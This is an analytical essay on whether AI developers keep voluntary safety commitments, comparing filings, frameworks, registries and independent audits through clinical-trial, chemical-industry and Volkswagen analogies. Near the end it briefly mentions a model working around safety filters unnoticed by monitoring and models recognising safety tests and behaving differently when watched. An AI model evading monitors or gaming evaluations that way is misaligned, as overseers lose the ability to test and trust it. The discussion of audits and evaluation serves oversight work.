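Developers kept some promises late. In Politico's April 2024 report on the delay in giving Britain's AI Safety Institute early access to models, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, called testing before release a nice idea but very difficult to implement. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, objected to companies having to jump through hoops in every country. Clark's point was reasonable at the time, because a new institute and a company in a hurry had to work out security, access and timing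 together. But the joint British and American tests later that year showed that these difficulties could be overcome.

Developers have also released models before publishing a transparency report, or without one. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published its model card about three weeks later. Google said it considered the first version experimental, but the public was already using the model, and a developer could postpone almost any report by calling a release an experiment. In April 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying that it was not a frontier model. That defence is consistent with the limited scope of the White House commitments.

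xAI's case is more serious. As Stelling and colleagues point out, it released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card, although its framework committed it to sharing evaluation results. Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, replied that the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities. If so, xAI had done the expensive part and left out the cheap one. It published a model card in August, about six weeks after the release.

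xAI published the final version of its framework that same month, without the draft's specific capability thresholds. Grok 4 had already exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyberattacks. The draft was not a firm commitment, but it was the only version outsiders could use to judge Grok 4 when the model was released, and the final version made that judgment harder.

A company can keep a promise to test a model before public release while its own staff use the model before testing is complete. The Future of Life Institute reports that OpenAI's outside testers finished their work only after a period of broad internal use. OpenAI was the only company in the index to disclose how its outside tests related to internal use, so its competitors may do the same or worse. Graders who penalise such disclosures risk rewarding companies that disclose nothing.

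### Rewriting the promise to pause

The promise that could burden developers most was to stop developing or releasing a model if its safeguards were not good enough. In an early version of its framework, Anthropic committed to pausing whenever its ability to build more powerful models outstripped its ability to follow its safety procedures. *Silent Revision* (2026), a study of undisclosed changes to safety frameworks, compares that wording with the current version. Anthropic now promises to delay development and deployment as needed to contain catastrophic risk, but only while it believes it has a significant lead.

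Anthropic said it wanted "more realistic unilateral commitments" that would be difficult but achievable, and that the whole industry needed to address the remaining risks together. A serious argument for this position is that if a careful company stops and its competitors do not, the world may get the same dangerous model a few months later from someone less careful. Google DeepMind similarly argues in its framework that some safeguards lose much of their value to society unless other developers adopt them too.

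The experts at the Future of Life Institute were not persuaded, and one wrote that Anthropic's retreat had undermined safety frameworks across the industry. The panel found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or abandoned their promises to pause, in OpenAI's case through the clause about competitors in its April 2025 framework. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) interprets the index as a sign that voluntary safety rules are eroding before governments have created a durable alternative.

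The critics have the better argument about how much outsiders can rely on the new wording. Competition was already intense in 2023, and the original promise was valuable because it did not depend on what other developers did. A promise to pause only while comfortably ahead applies when pausing is easiest, but lapses when competitors are close and a company is most tempted to cut corners. The new version may still be more honest if Anthropic would never have kept the old promise. But anyone who relied on the old wording had less protection than they thought.

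Companies do not always announce these changes clearly. Anthropic also removed a commitment to delete model weights. According to *Silent Revision*, Anthropic announced that it was dropping hard unilateral commitments as a class but did not mention this one. A reader would have had to compare the two versions to notice. Doing this for every revision takes persistence. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's framework since September 2023, five of them from 2026.

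A company that learns from its tests should update its rules, so frequent revision is not in itself a bad sign. But Stelling and colleagues found that some commitments had weakened without clear justification, and that outsiders cannot easily tell a sensible update from a weakened commitment unless the company lists its changes and gives reasons. California now requires large developers to justify material changes, which should make unjustified weakening easier to spot.

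### Do companies keep the promises that cost them least?

This explanation fits much of the record. In the White House study, all 16 companies earned the point for reporting what their models can do, which also helps them advertise the models. Only five earned the point for reporting safety evaluations, although both kinds of information can go in the same document. Part of the gap comes from strict scoring. Microsoft, for example, lost the point because its report left out tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. All 16 companies also got credit for joining a forum for sharing information, since they belonged to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute, but only OpenAI and Anthropic got credit for sharing non-public information with the government.

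The promise to pause is even stronger evidence. A leading developer that kept it could lose its position in the market, and all four leading developers that the Future of Life Institute examined on this point have weakened it.

But companies have also neglected promises that would take little money or work to keep. Mistral could write a safety framework in a few weeks, and a model card for Grok 4 would have cost xAI almost nothing compared with training the model. Half of the companies in the White House study scored zero on encouraging outsiders to report flaws, although many large technology companies already pay for such reports. Publication can still hurt a company by revealing that it did little testing or by giving a regulator something to enforce. But an explanation that counts every kind of embarrassment and legal risk as a cost can fit any broken promise, so it is uninformative.

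Cost does not fully explain the low scores for protecting model weights either. Good security is expensive, but developers have a strong commercial reason to protect the weights, which are among their most valuable assets. The study counted only published evidence, so some of the zeros probably reflect secrecy. For the same reason, the study cannot separate promises that are cheap to keep from promises that are easy to document.

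Anthropic has also kept expensive promises. The Future of Life Institute reports that the company, concerned about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, refused the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use of its model and lost the contract. Anthropic also restricted access to its Mythos model, which could find and exploit unknown software flaws without human help, and gave the public only a safeguarded successor. These decisions lost it customers in the short run, though they may have helped its reputation.

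The record suggests that companies have been most reliable when they promised something they already did or had their own reasons to do, such as describing a model's abilities or, for the leading developers, publishing a framework. They have been less reliable about meeting deadlines and disclosing unfavourable details, and least reliable about promises to give up a competitive advantage. A pledge that only describes current practice is still useful because it makes a later retreat visible. But a company's keeping such a pledge is little evidence that it would also keep a promise to stop.

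## Which tells an outsider more, a filing or a commitment?

Developers have been least reliable about their most burdensome promises. A legal duty to report may not fix this, because the laws often require different information from what developers volunteer, and officials see much of it while the public does not.

Larkfield is an imaginary developer with annual revenue just above $500 million. Its only model, Lark, took 2 × 10²⁶ operations to train. Larkfield offers a chatbot based on Lark to the public in China, the European Union and New York. It makes one claim of each of the six kinds. It says that Lark is the model behind the chatbot, that it followed its safety framework before the release, and that Lark gives little help with biological weapons. It also says that its filters block dangerous requests, that its model weights are well protected, and that it monitors how its own staff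 use Lark.

The table below assumes that Larkfield has signed the EU's Code of Practice. The New York column includes only what Larkfield routinely sends to the state. New York will also make the company publish a framework and a transparency report, but these would resemble the voluntary documents in the last column.

| Kind of claim | Chinese filing | EU filing | New York filing | Voluntary framework |
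|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Company, product and filing number, but few updates | Training compute, how the developer built the model, changes since earlier versions | Company's names, offices, owners and contacts, but no models | Which models the framework covers |
| Process | Self-assessment report, rules for data labellers | Why the developer accepts the remaining risk | Nothing | Steps the developer promises to take before release |
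| Test results | Scores on prohibited content, which officials can check | Results, with sample inputs and outputs | Nothing | Danger thresholds and planned tests, with results in the system card |
| Safeguards | Blocked keywords, test accounts with filters on and off | Description of the safeguards | Nothing | Safeguards promised at each threshold |
| Security | General protection against hackers | Description of security measures | Nothing | Promised level of security, in general terms |
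| Internal use | Nothing | No separate summary | Confidential risk summary every three months | Sometimes a promise to monitor |

Filings do best on identity and coverage. Larkfield must file whether or not it cares about its reputation, and a competitor that doesn't file breaks the law. Outsiders learn nothing from voluntary frameworks about the companies that never wrote one. New York's legislators had this problem in mind. According to the findings in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the bill behind the final RAISE Act, publishing a framework was already best practice among major developers, but not all of them gave information that was "consistent and sufficient".

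Frameworks often contain more about dangerous capabilities than filings do. Larkfield's framework would set out how much help with a biological weapon is too much, which the Chinese filing does not measure, and New York's disclosure statement would not mention Lark. The EU model report covers the subject in more depth than a framework, but it goes to the AI Office, so officials in Brussels would know the most about Lark. Members of the public, wherever they lived, would learn most from the framework and the system card.

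None of these documents shows that the results are complete or true. Suppose Larkfield ran eight tests on biological weapons, three went badly, and it reported only the other five. Chinese officials would not look into the subject, and readers of the system card would see five reassuring results. The AI Office could study the sample outputs and ask questions, but it would have to suspect there were other tests. Someone would need to compare the report with Larkfield's internal records to be sure.

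A legal duty can at least preserve the evidence for such a comparison. New York will let developers redact their published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns permit, and keep the full text for five years. A company that redacts a voluntary report has neither obligation.

### When does it pay to overstate a claim?

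Larkfield would know that it had left out three tests. If it cared only about money, it would compare what it gains from the overstatement with what it expects to lose. Let G be the gain, p the chance of being caught, F the fine, and R the loss of reputation and sales. The prospect of exposure deters the company only if

p(F + R) > G

New York's fine for a first violation is at most $1 million. If p is 10%, the expected fine is at most $100,000, or 0.02% of $500 million in revenue. Lost sales could cost much more. Suppose the overstatement lets Larkfield launch on time, which is worth $5 million, and exposure would cost it $30 million in sales.

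| | p | F | R | Expected loss, p(F + R) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First violation in New York | 10% | $1 million | $30 million | $3.1 million |
| Later violation in New York | 10% | $3 million | $30 million | $3.3 million |
| Fine raised to $10 million | 10% | $10 million | $30 million | $4.0 million |
| Chance of being caught doubled | 20% | $1 million | $30 million | $6.2 million |

Only the last change makes the overstatement unprofitable. Doubling p doubles the whole expected loss, while doubling the $1 million fine adds $100,000, or about 3%. Both states considered a maximum fine of $10 million. New York cut its maximum from $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, Morrison Foerster reports, and California's legislature also reduced its maximum from $10 million, according to a California State Assembly analysis. In this example, those cuts matter less than whether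 either state can detect a false claim.

The result depends on R being large. If customers didn't care about the false claim, R would be close to zero, and with p at 10% the fine would have to exceed $50 million to outweigh a $5 million gain. Customers may well care less about a biological weapons test than about a leak of their own data. Part of the damage may also fall on other companies. Lenox (2004) points out in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* that a whole industry often bears the costs of failing to regulate itself. If Larkfield's false claim made the public distrust every AI developer, R would include only Larkfield's share of the loss.

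The formula also treats exposure and punishment as one event, but a company can face either without the other. New York and California both exempt reasonable statements made in good faith, so a journalist could expose an error that a court would excuse. New York prohibits all frontier developers from making materially false statements about catastrophic risk, but the section of the bill that sets the $1 million and $3 million penalties mentions only large developers.

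Thousands of people can read a public framework, but they have no right to see the evidence behind it. Only a few officials read a confidential filing, though they may be able to demand more information. A false statement in a confidential filing also puts the developer's reputation at less risk, unless the authority makes it public.

California's SB 53 relies heavily on chance discoveries of violations. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, objects in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, and expects enforcement to depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. In *Trust but Verify*, Scott Singer and colleagues are more positive about the law but conclude that California needs to strengthen its capacity to evaluate models.

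### The arguments over a national registry

None of the three filing systems gives a government a detailed record of every advanced model in use. *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models* (Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly, 2023) proposed a registry that would. Developers of the largest models would have to tell the government each model's size, training methods, training data and known capabilities. The entries would be confidential, unlike those in the public database that the draft EU AI Act proposed at the time. A developer that filed a deceptive entry could lose its registration, and using an unregistered model would be illegal.

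Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, explains how mandatory registration might work. A developer would report the tests it had done but would not have to run or pass any particular test. Business customers would have to check that a model was registered, much as employers check that a new worker has permission to work in the country. Foreign developers would then have to register to find customers. The government would also gain an "off-switch", because suspending a registration would require customers to stop using the model.

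A registry would give officials a full list of the most advanced models, which voluntary reports cannot guarantee. It would also make the records easier to compare, since every developer would answer the same questions. The government could introduce a standard form without first deciding how dangerous AI is. Hadfield argues that officials need the information in these filings to settle that question, and that the registry's staff would gain expertise by working with it. *AI Model Registries* (2024) similarly recommends a centralised database as a foundation for later rules.

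Developers would also be liable for false entries. The duty on customers would help catch companies that hadn't registered, but it would do little to expose false information. A hospital could see that Lark was in the registry, but not that Larkfield had left out three tests. Because the proposal does not require any particular tests, a developer that tested very little would have little to disclose.

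Critics of filing systems worry about paperwork. Ball and Ramakrishnan, two American legal and policy writers, make this objection to rules based on training compute in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025). Companies may try to keep their models just below the threshold, and regulators may respond by investigating how they train them, which could add a substantial burden without a matching gain in safety. Hadfield replies that a well-run developer should already have the information a registry would request, though she accepts that governments must weigh the burden against the benefits. Her reply is convincing for a short form, but it would be less so if the form grew into a review before launch, as China's did.

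Entries can also go out of date, as China's registry shows, and an outdated entry could mislead officials more than a missing one. Hadfield suggests that a customer's software could check a model's registration each time it uses the model. This would confirm that the registration was still valid, but not that the description was accurate. Regular updates, such as those the EU's Code requires, would help more.

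People may also mistake registration for approval. China's police have warned that a filing is not proof of safety, even though officials there test the model. Under Hadfield's proposal the government would not certify anything, but customers who had to check the registry before every purchase might still treat an entry as a seal of quality. A clear notice in the registry that nobody had verified the entries could reduce this risk.

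The most serious objection is that a registry could lead to political control of content, which is already the focus of China's reviews. Hadfield and her co-authors propose no rules on content, and their registry would begin with disclosure alone. But a power to suspend models would let the government control which ones people can use. An administration might be tempted to use that power against a developer it was in a dispute with, as the Trump administration was with Anthropic in 2026. A law could limit this danger by listing the grounds for a suspension and allowing a quick appeal to a court.

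### Should the law cover companies instead of models?

Ball and Ramakrishnan would apply the law to companies. In their example, it would cover a developer that spent more than $1 billion a year on advanced AI research and development. They compare AI with banking, where products change quickly and a failure in the company's processes can suddenly make a safe product risky. A medicine, by contrast, rarely becomes more dangerous after it leaves the factory, so it makes sense to regulate each medicine separately.

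*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) argues that training compute is becoming a worse guide to what a model can do. OpenAI's small model o1-mini outperformed many larger ones at coding and mathematics in 2024, although it almost certainly fell below the 10²⁶ threshold for training compute. Models can also perform better when they have more computing power to work through a question, which that threshold doesn't measure. According to the paper, relying on training compute was convenient while progress depended mainly on scale, because regulators could follow that progress by tracking scarce resources such as chips and energy.

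Even measuring training compute is difficult. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether a developer should count failed training runs, or the computing power used to generate artificial training data. New York's law counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning but does not mention artificial data. States could answer such questions differently, so the same model might be covered in one state and exempt in another.

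*Regulating the AI Frontier*, from Georgetown's CSET, gives the case for keeping compute thresholds. For a given type of model, training compute is strongly correlated with capability, and it is fairly easy to define and verify. A high threshold also spares small developers. A spending threshold would spare them too, but it could miss a company that found a cheap way to build a dangerous model.

The two approaches complement each other for checking safety claims. Larkfield's claims about process, security and internal use concern the company as a whole. A file on Lark would not show that a dismissed employee still had access to the weights, or that staff had combined Lark with a more dangerous system. But nobody can check a test result or a safeguard without knowing which version of the model it applies to. New York's law uses both compute and revenue as triggers, but its disclosure statement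 identifies only the company.

### Clinical trials: a legal duty without enforcement

US law requires the sponsors of many clinical trials to post their results on the public registry ClinicalTrials.gov within a year of collecting the main data. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can fine a sponsor more than $10,000 a day for missing the deadline. In *Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov* (2020), DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre assessed how well this worked. They downloaded the whole registry, which had 316,342 trials in September 2019, and applied the legal criteria to find the 4,209 whose results were due.

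Sponsors had reported results for 1,722 of these trials (40.9%) on time and for 2,686 (63.8%) in total, including late reports. The proportion reported on time had not improved since July 2018. DeVito and colleagues estimated that the FDA could have collected more than $4 billion in fines, but they found no record that it had imposed any. An FDA analyst told them that the agency aimed for voluntary compliance. The fine, F in the deterrence formula, was large, but the chance of paying it was close to zero. The researchers suggest that this may explain the poor record, although they had no period of strict enforcement for comparison.

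AI regulators have an easier task in some respects, because they need to watch only a few large developers, whereas thousands of trials were due to report results. Sponsors with the most registered trials also had about 12 times the odds of reporting on time of those with the fewest, and companies had about three times the odds of universities and other non-industry sponsors outside the US government. A large AI developer with a legal department probably has more in common with a drug company than with a small university laboratory.

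The study also shows the value of a public registry, which let outsiders calculate the compliance rate by showing which trials existed and when each report was due. The law holds sponsors to what they enter in the registry, so entering a wrong date did not excuse a missed deadline. Nobody outside government could do the same calculation for New York's incident reports and internal-use summaries, which the law keeps confidential. The state could allow this for the summaries by publishing how many were due and how many arrived, without revealing their contents.

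The comparison is weaker for the accuracy of results, because DeVito and colleagues checked whether results had appeared, not whether they were correct. Trial sponsors also register the outcomes they plan to measure, so a reader can notice if one is missing from the results, but an AI developer can usually choose which tests to report after seeing the scores.

### Responsible Care: a pledge without sanctions

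The US chemical industry launched its Responsible Care programme in 1989, five years after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Every member of the main trade association had to adopt the programme's ten principles and six codes, with more than 100 management practices. Like AI safety frameworks, the codes prescribed procedures and let each company set its own targets. Members graded their own progress, no outsider had to verify it, and the association had never expelled a company for falling short.

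King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) tested whether members had reduced their pollution faster than other chemical companies. It covered 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. King and Lenox weighted each facility's emissions by toxicity and compared the result with the level expected for its size and type of production.

Companies with worse pollution than their peers were more likely to be members. Members improved their relative performance more slowly than non-members, but the difference was no longer statistically significant after controlling for fixed differences between companies. That test was weak because few companies joined or left during the period. The study therefore provides no evidence that the pledge helped, and only weak evidence that it did harm. It also measured only emissions, so members may have made more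 progress on accidents or workers' safety.

The whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half, and King and Lenox had to compare members with non-members to see that the pledge had probably not caused the improvement. Data on members alone could easily have made the programme look like a success. The same comparison would be difficult in AI, where most of the leading developers have signed similar pledges. King and Lenox also warn that a shared code can act as a "smoke screen" by making careful and careless companies look alike.

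AI pledges might work better than Responsible Care did. State laws now provide penalties for large developers that break their published frameworks, and there are far fewer companies to watch. King and Lenox point to the American nuclear industry, where a small group of companies regulated itself more successfully. Its industry body could report a plant to the government regulator, which in one case ordered a shutdown. But government regulation had also reduced competition between nuclear companies, whereas AI developers compete intensely.

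The researchers could test the chemical industry's pledge only because a separate law made companies report each facility's emissions. AI has no comparable public record of how often models evade monitoring or help with dangerous requests. If developers had to file these figures in a standard form, outsiders could also use them to judge the voluntary promises.

The chemical industry later made its programme stricter. By 2002 it had replaced the original codes and added a mandatory security programme with third-party verification, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). King's later article, *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation* (Tuck School of Business), says that more successful programmes often combine outside compliance checks with pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation.

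The Trump administration is considering a self-regulatory organisation for AI. An article in Lawfare recommends a version in which every frontier developer would have to follow the organisation's rules and could not avoid them by declining to join. The organisation could enforce its rules directly, subject to appeal to a government supervisor and then a federal court, but it would still need reliable evidence of what developers were doing.

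## What can only an independent audit confirm?

Developers' files already contain much of the evidence that regulators and customers lack. Larkfield's logs, for example, would include the three bad tests on biological weapons that it left out of its system card.

### The evidence inside the company

Test logs can show which results a developer left out, but they may not show how hard its testers tried. A poor score on a dangerous task may mean the model is weak or the testers gave up early. To tell the difference, an outsider needs to know which version of the model the testers used, how long they spent, what tools they gave it and whether they trained it further on the task.

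Outside testers face the same problem because they are often short of time. AEF-1, a standard that several evaluation organisations have adopted voluntarily, says that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. NPR reports that SecureBio agreed to assess an earlier Astra model in five days, received four, and had to narrow its assessment.

The strength of a safeguard depends on settings that users never see, such as how suspicious a request must look before a filter blocks it. An auditor could compare the settings in the live product with those the developer tested. To check security claims, the auditor would want a list of who can access the model weights, the results of past break-in attempts, and permission to hire specialists to attempt a new break-in.

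To check claims about internal use, an auditor needs a list of every model running inside the company, including unreleased ones. The auditor can check that list against records of computing use, since a large undisclosed training run would leave computing use that the listed models don't explain. The incident log would show whether the company told California everything it was required to. Minutes, release checklists and interviews would show whether the safety team objected to a release and what managers did about it.

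Auditors can have different degrees of access to the model itself. With black-box access, they send requests and read the answers, much as a customer does, although the developer may also switch off the filters or supply several versions of the model. With white-box access, they can examine everything, including the model's weights and internal calculations. Grey-box access falls between the two.

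Developers reasonably worry that an auditor with deep access could leak trade secrets or even the model's weights. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors work on the company's premises or on computers the company issues and monitors. They also describe software that lets testers evaluate a model without either side revealing its secrets. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried such software, but only on small models outside commercial use. If a company refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues say the auditor should count the refusal against it, as financial auditors do.

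### Four levels of assurance

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed a system of audits that would use this kind of evidence. They define auditing as both verifying a developer's safety and security claims and evaluating its systems and practices against relevant standards. Without the standards, a company could pass by claiming very little. For example, an auditor could easily confirm that a company had thought about safety before a release, but nobody would learn much from that.

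The audits would cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, information security failures, and harms from people's interaction with AI, such as emotional dependence. They would also cover the whole company, including its unreleased models, computing hardware and decision-making.

Brundage and colleagues argue for this wide scope because a correct finding about one part of a company can mislead people about the rest. The company may control its main chatbot well while its staff use a stronger model with fewer restrictions. A model that refuses harmful requests in a chat may still cause harm as part of an agent that takes many steps in a row. Protecting the public product well does little good if a thief can copy the weights from its training computers.

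The proposal has four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which differ in how much the auditor examines and how much they take on trust.

| Level | Duration | Main access | What the auditor can detect | What the auditor may miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Typically a few weeks | Black-box access to several versions, some internal documents, interviews with key staff | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out, glaring gaps between policies and documents | Abilities that are hard to draw out, gaps between documents and practice, any deliberate concealment |
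| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Grey-box access, samples of logs, records of decisions, interviews across several teams | Negligence, selective reporting of test results, gaps between policy and practice in the areas examined | Problems outside the sample, hidden training runs, sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models, any system or decision, continuous monitoring | Most concealment, major undisclosed training runs | Extremely sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself |
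| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records across all hardware, unannounced inspections, several independent teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Completely new ways of cheating |

An AAL-1 auditor relies heavily on what the company says and can conclude only that nothing looked badly wrong. An AAL-2 auditor relies mainly on evidence they gathered directly, but still assumes that the company is not actively deceiving them. An AAL-3 conclusion is very likely to be true, but someone who expected the company to cheat at every opportunity would not rely on it when the stakes were very high. AAL-4 is for parties that distrustful, such as the American and Chinese governments if they ever had to verify each other's compliance with an AI safety agreement.

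Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI, which they define as general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the state of the art. They recommend AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers, who might be defined, for example, as companies that had a system within three months of the state of the art at some point in the past year. They do not yet recommend the two higher levels for anyone, though they want the leading companies to begin pilots.

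By very rough estimates, an AAL-1 audit might cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and audits at the higher levels several million dollars a year. In January, Brundage and colleagues expected AAL-2 to become practical by mid-2026. They thought AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year, but only with heavy investment.

The levels are useful because readers can see from them what the auditor did not check. Financial audits have often had what accountants call an expectations gap, in which the public believes that an audit rules out fraud while the auditor promises only reasonable assurance. Readers could also misunderstand the levels, because a high number describes how deeply the auditor looked, not how safe the company is; an AAL-3 audit could conclude with great confidence that a developer's safeguards are very poor.

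The proposal is less developed on what auditors should check companies against. In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage acknowledges that the paper provides only a vision and that auditing standards need much more detail. Some staff at AVERI, the think tank he co-founded to promote such audits, helped write AEF-1, which he calls an early "bronze standard". Until a stricter standard exists, auditors would have to rely largely on the developer's own framework and on laws that leave most of the details to the developer. A company with a vague framework could do well even in a very thorough audit.

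### One claim at two levels

Larkfield claims that Lark gives little help with biological weapons. An AAL-1 auditor might spend three weeks running its own biology tests with the filters off, reading Larkfield's summary of the company's testing, and interviewing the head of safety. If Lark readily gave dangerous help, the auditor would probably notice. But if the three bad results came from long exercises in which experts worked with the model for days, the auditor might not have time to repeat those exercises.

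Larkfield would sign a statement that it had disclosed all the relevant results, and the auditor would largely have to accept it. The auditor could then truthfully report that three weeks of testing had found no evidence that the model gives serious help with biological weapons, and readers would still not know about the three missing tests.

An AAL-2 auditor would spend months on the audit, repeat some of Larkfield's tests and read samples of its logs. Suppose Larkfield ran its eight tests in eight different weeks, and the auditor reads the logs for four of those weeks, chosen at random. Only five of the 70 ways to choose four weeks out of eight avoid all three bad tests, so the auditor would have about a 93% chance of coming across at least one.

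An independent audit would change Larkfield's incentives. With a 10% chance of exposure, its expected loss from overstating the claim was $3.1 million, less than the $5 million it stood to gain. If an audit raised that chance to 93% and the auditor published the finding, the expected loss would be almost $29 million. The audit might cost about $1 million, or 0.2% of Larkfield's revenue.

The auditor would still have to find out why a test was missing. Larkfield might have dropped it for a sound reason, such as a faulty answer key. Emails from the time could show whether anyone had raised the fault before seeing the score. An outsider who has only the system card can't investigate this, because the card would not mention the test.

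The 93% also depends on the logs being complete. If Larkfield had deleted records, or had run the bad tests on a system it never disclosed, an AAL-2 auditor would probably miss the omission. An AAL-3 auditor would have a better chance of finding it, because they could compare the logs with records of how the company used its computers.

### Who else could find out?

Outsiders can sometimes learn what a company has left out even without an audit, because they can test claims about a product that anyone can buy without the company's help. The car industry provides a famous example.

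American law requires manufacturers to certify that their cars meet emission limits. *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014) tested three certified diesel cars on Californian roads with portable measuring equipment. One car emitted 15 to 35 times the limit for nitrogen oxides, and another 5 to 20 times. Both stayed below the limit when a state laboratory put them through the official test cycle. The third car exceeded the limit on the road only on hilly rural routes.

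WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) later confirmed that the two high-emitting cars were Volkswagens. *EPA's In-Use Emissions Testing and Volkswagen's "Defeat Devices"* (Yacobucci, 2015) reports that neither the manufacturers' own programme for testing cars after production nor the spot checks by the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had indicated anything wrong. The EPA tested only a few dozen vehicles a year. European regulators, who relied more on government testing before sale, had not found the problem either.

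The road tests showed that the cars did not perform as certified, but they did not show why. Thompson and colleagues cautioned that their conclusions applied only to the three cars they tested. Volkswagen at first blamed a software problem that it said a voluntary recall would fix. The EPA and California investigated further and demanded an explanation. In September 2015, more than a year after the study, Volkswagen admitted that its software recognised official tests and switched on full emission controls only during them, according to the California Air Resources Board's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*. The allegations covered about 482,000 cars in the United States.

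Researchers can test a public chatbot in a similar way, by trying to get past its filters or checking whether it refuses the requests that its developer says it refuses. They have one advantage over an auditor, because the developer does not know which customers are testers and cannot prepare for them. But a developer can suspend the account of anyone who keeps asking about weapons, so Brundage and colleagues want legal and contractual protection for researchers who act in good faith. AI testers also have no standard as clear as an emission limit in grams per kilometre, so two careful teams could disagree about whether a model's advice amounts to serious help with a weapon.

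Employees can reveal things that no test of a public product would show, such as an unpublished result or an objection that managers overruled. An employee who attended the meeting where a release was decided may know more about the decision than an auditor who reads the minutes. But most employees see only part of the company, and they can lose their jobs for speaking up.

OpenAI dismissed three employees in October 2026 for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. According to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), two of them believe the company fired them because of how they communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. One of the two wrote that his former colleagues were afraid to speak. If so, that fear would also be a problem for auditors, who depend on honest interviews with staff.

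Government inspectors can compel a company to answer. China's police found problems with training data at companies that had already completed their filings, and the FTC has subpoenaed OpenAI's and Anthropic's incident records. An inspector with the same access, time and expertise as an auditor could confirm everything the auditor could. But inspectors often arrive after something has gone wrong, and few agencies have the staff to examine every developer in depth.

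Only an independent audit can confirm confidential claims about companies where nothing has visibly gone wrong. For example, a company may claim that its published test results are complete, that managers followed the release process, that the safeguards in service are the ones it tested, and that no riskier model is running internally. A single leaked document could disprove any of these claims, but to confirm one, someone with wide access to the company has to look everywhere that evidence against it would be.

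### What a clean audit leaves open

Even an auditor with complete access cannot test every possible use of a model. Suppose an auditor tries 2,000 times to get past a model's safeguards and never succeeds. If each attempt has the same chance p of succeeding, and the attempts are independent, the probability of 2,000 failed attempts is (1 − p)²⁰⁰⁰. The highest value of p that is still compatible with this result at 95% confidence is the one that makes the probability 5%:

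(1 − p)²⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 ÷ 2,000 = 0.15%

Medical researchers use the same calculation for side effects that do not appear in a trial. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* calls it the rule of three. If none of n patients has the side effect, the upper limit on its rate is 3/n. A safeguard that passed all 2,000 tests could therefore still fail up to 1,500 times in a million similar uses. The true number may be much lower, or zero, but the tests alone cannot show that.

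| Tests without a failure | Highest plausible failure rate | Possible failures in a million similar uses |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 2,000 | 0.15% | 1,500 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

Two thousand tests may be plenty if the failure is an occasional rude answer from a chatbot. But if the failure could help someone start an epidemic, even one in a million might be too many, and no team of human experts could run the three million careful tests needed to rule out that rate. Automated tests are much cheaper but often repetitive. If the 2,000 tests consisted of 40 scenarios with 50 rewordings each, they might tell the auditor little more than 40 independent tests would. The upper limit on the failure rate would then be about 7%.

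The calculation also assumes that the auditor recognises every failure. If the software that grades the answers catches only half of the failures, the upper limit doubles to 0.3%. Attackers also keep trying until something works, unlike average users. If each attempt had a 0.15% chance of success, someone who made 500 independent attempts would have about a 53% chance of succeeding at least once. The auditor therefore needs to check how quickly the developer notices and bans such people, as well as how often a single request gets through.

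Access to internal records can improve these estimates. For example, outsiders do not know how often Anthropic's monitoring failed to notice Mythos 5.1 working around safety filters. An auditor could read a random sample of 30,000 outputs that the monitoring had passed as harmless. If careful reading turned up no such case, the auditor could be 95% confident that they occurred in no more than about one in 10,000 of the passed outputs. *Missing data as data* points out that finding no cases in nearly a whole population is much stronger evidence than finding none in a small part of it. This is a good reason to let auditors search complete logs, provided that nobody has falsified them.

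Running more tests does not necessarily show whether a model has a dangerous ability. Testers who use a poor method can repeat it thousands of times and still miss what a better method would reveal. An auditor can reduce this risk by removing the model's refusals, giving it better tools and training it further on the task. If the ability still does not appear, the auditor can say only that these methods did not draw it out in the time available. Security claims have the same limitation. A foreign intelligence service with more time and money might steal the model's weights even if hired hackers fail.

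A model may also behave differently because someone is testing it. NPR quotes the OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam, who warned that models are becoming so aware of their situation that "we are losing the ability to evaluate them" when they believe nobody is watching. Lawfare, summarising an April 2026 interview with Brundage, called the task of making safety evaluations proof against deception the "Volkswagen problem". Volkswagen deliberately wrote software to recognise emissions tests, but a model could learn to recognise safety tests without its developer intending it, so an auditor could get misleading results even when the developer is honest.

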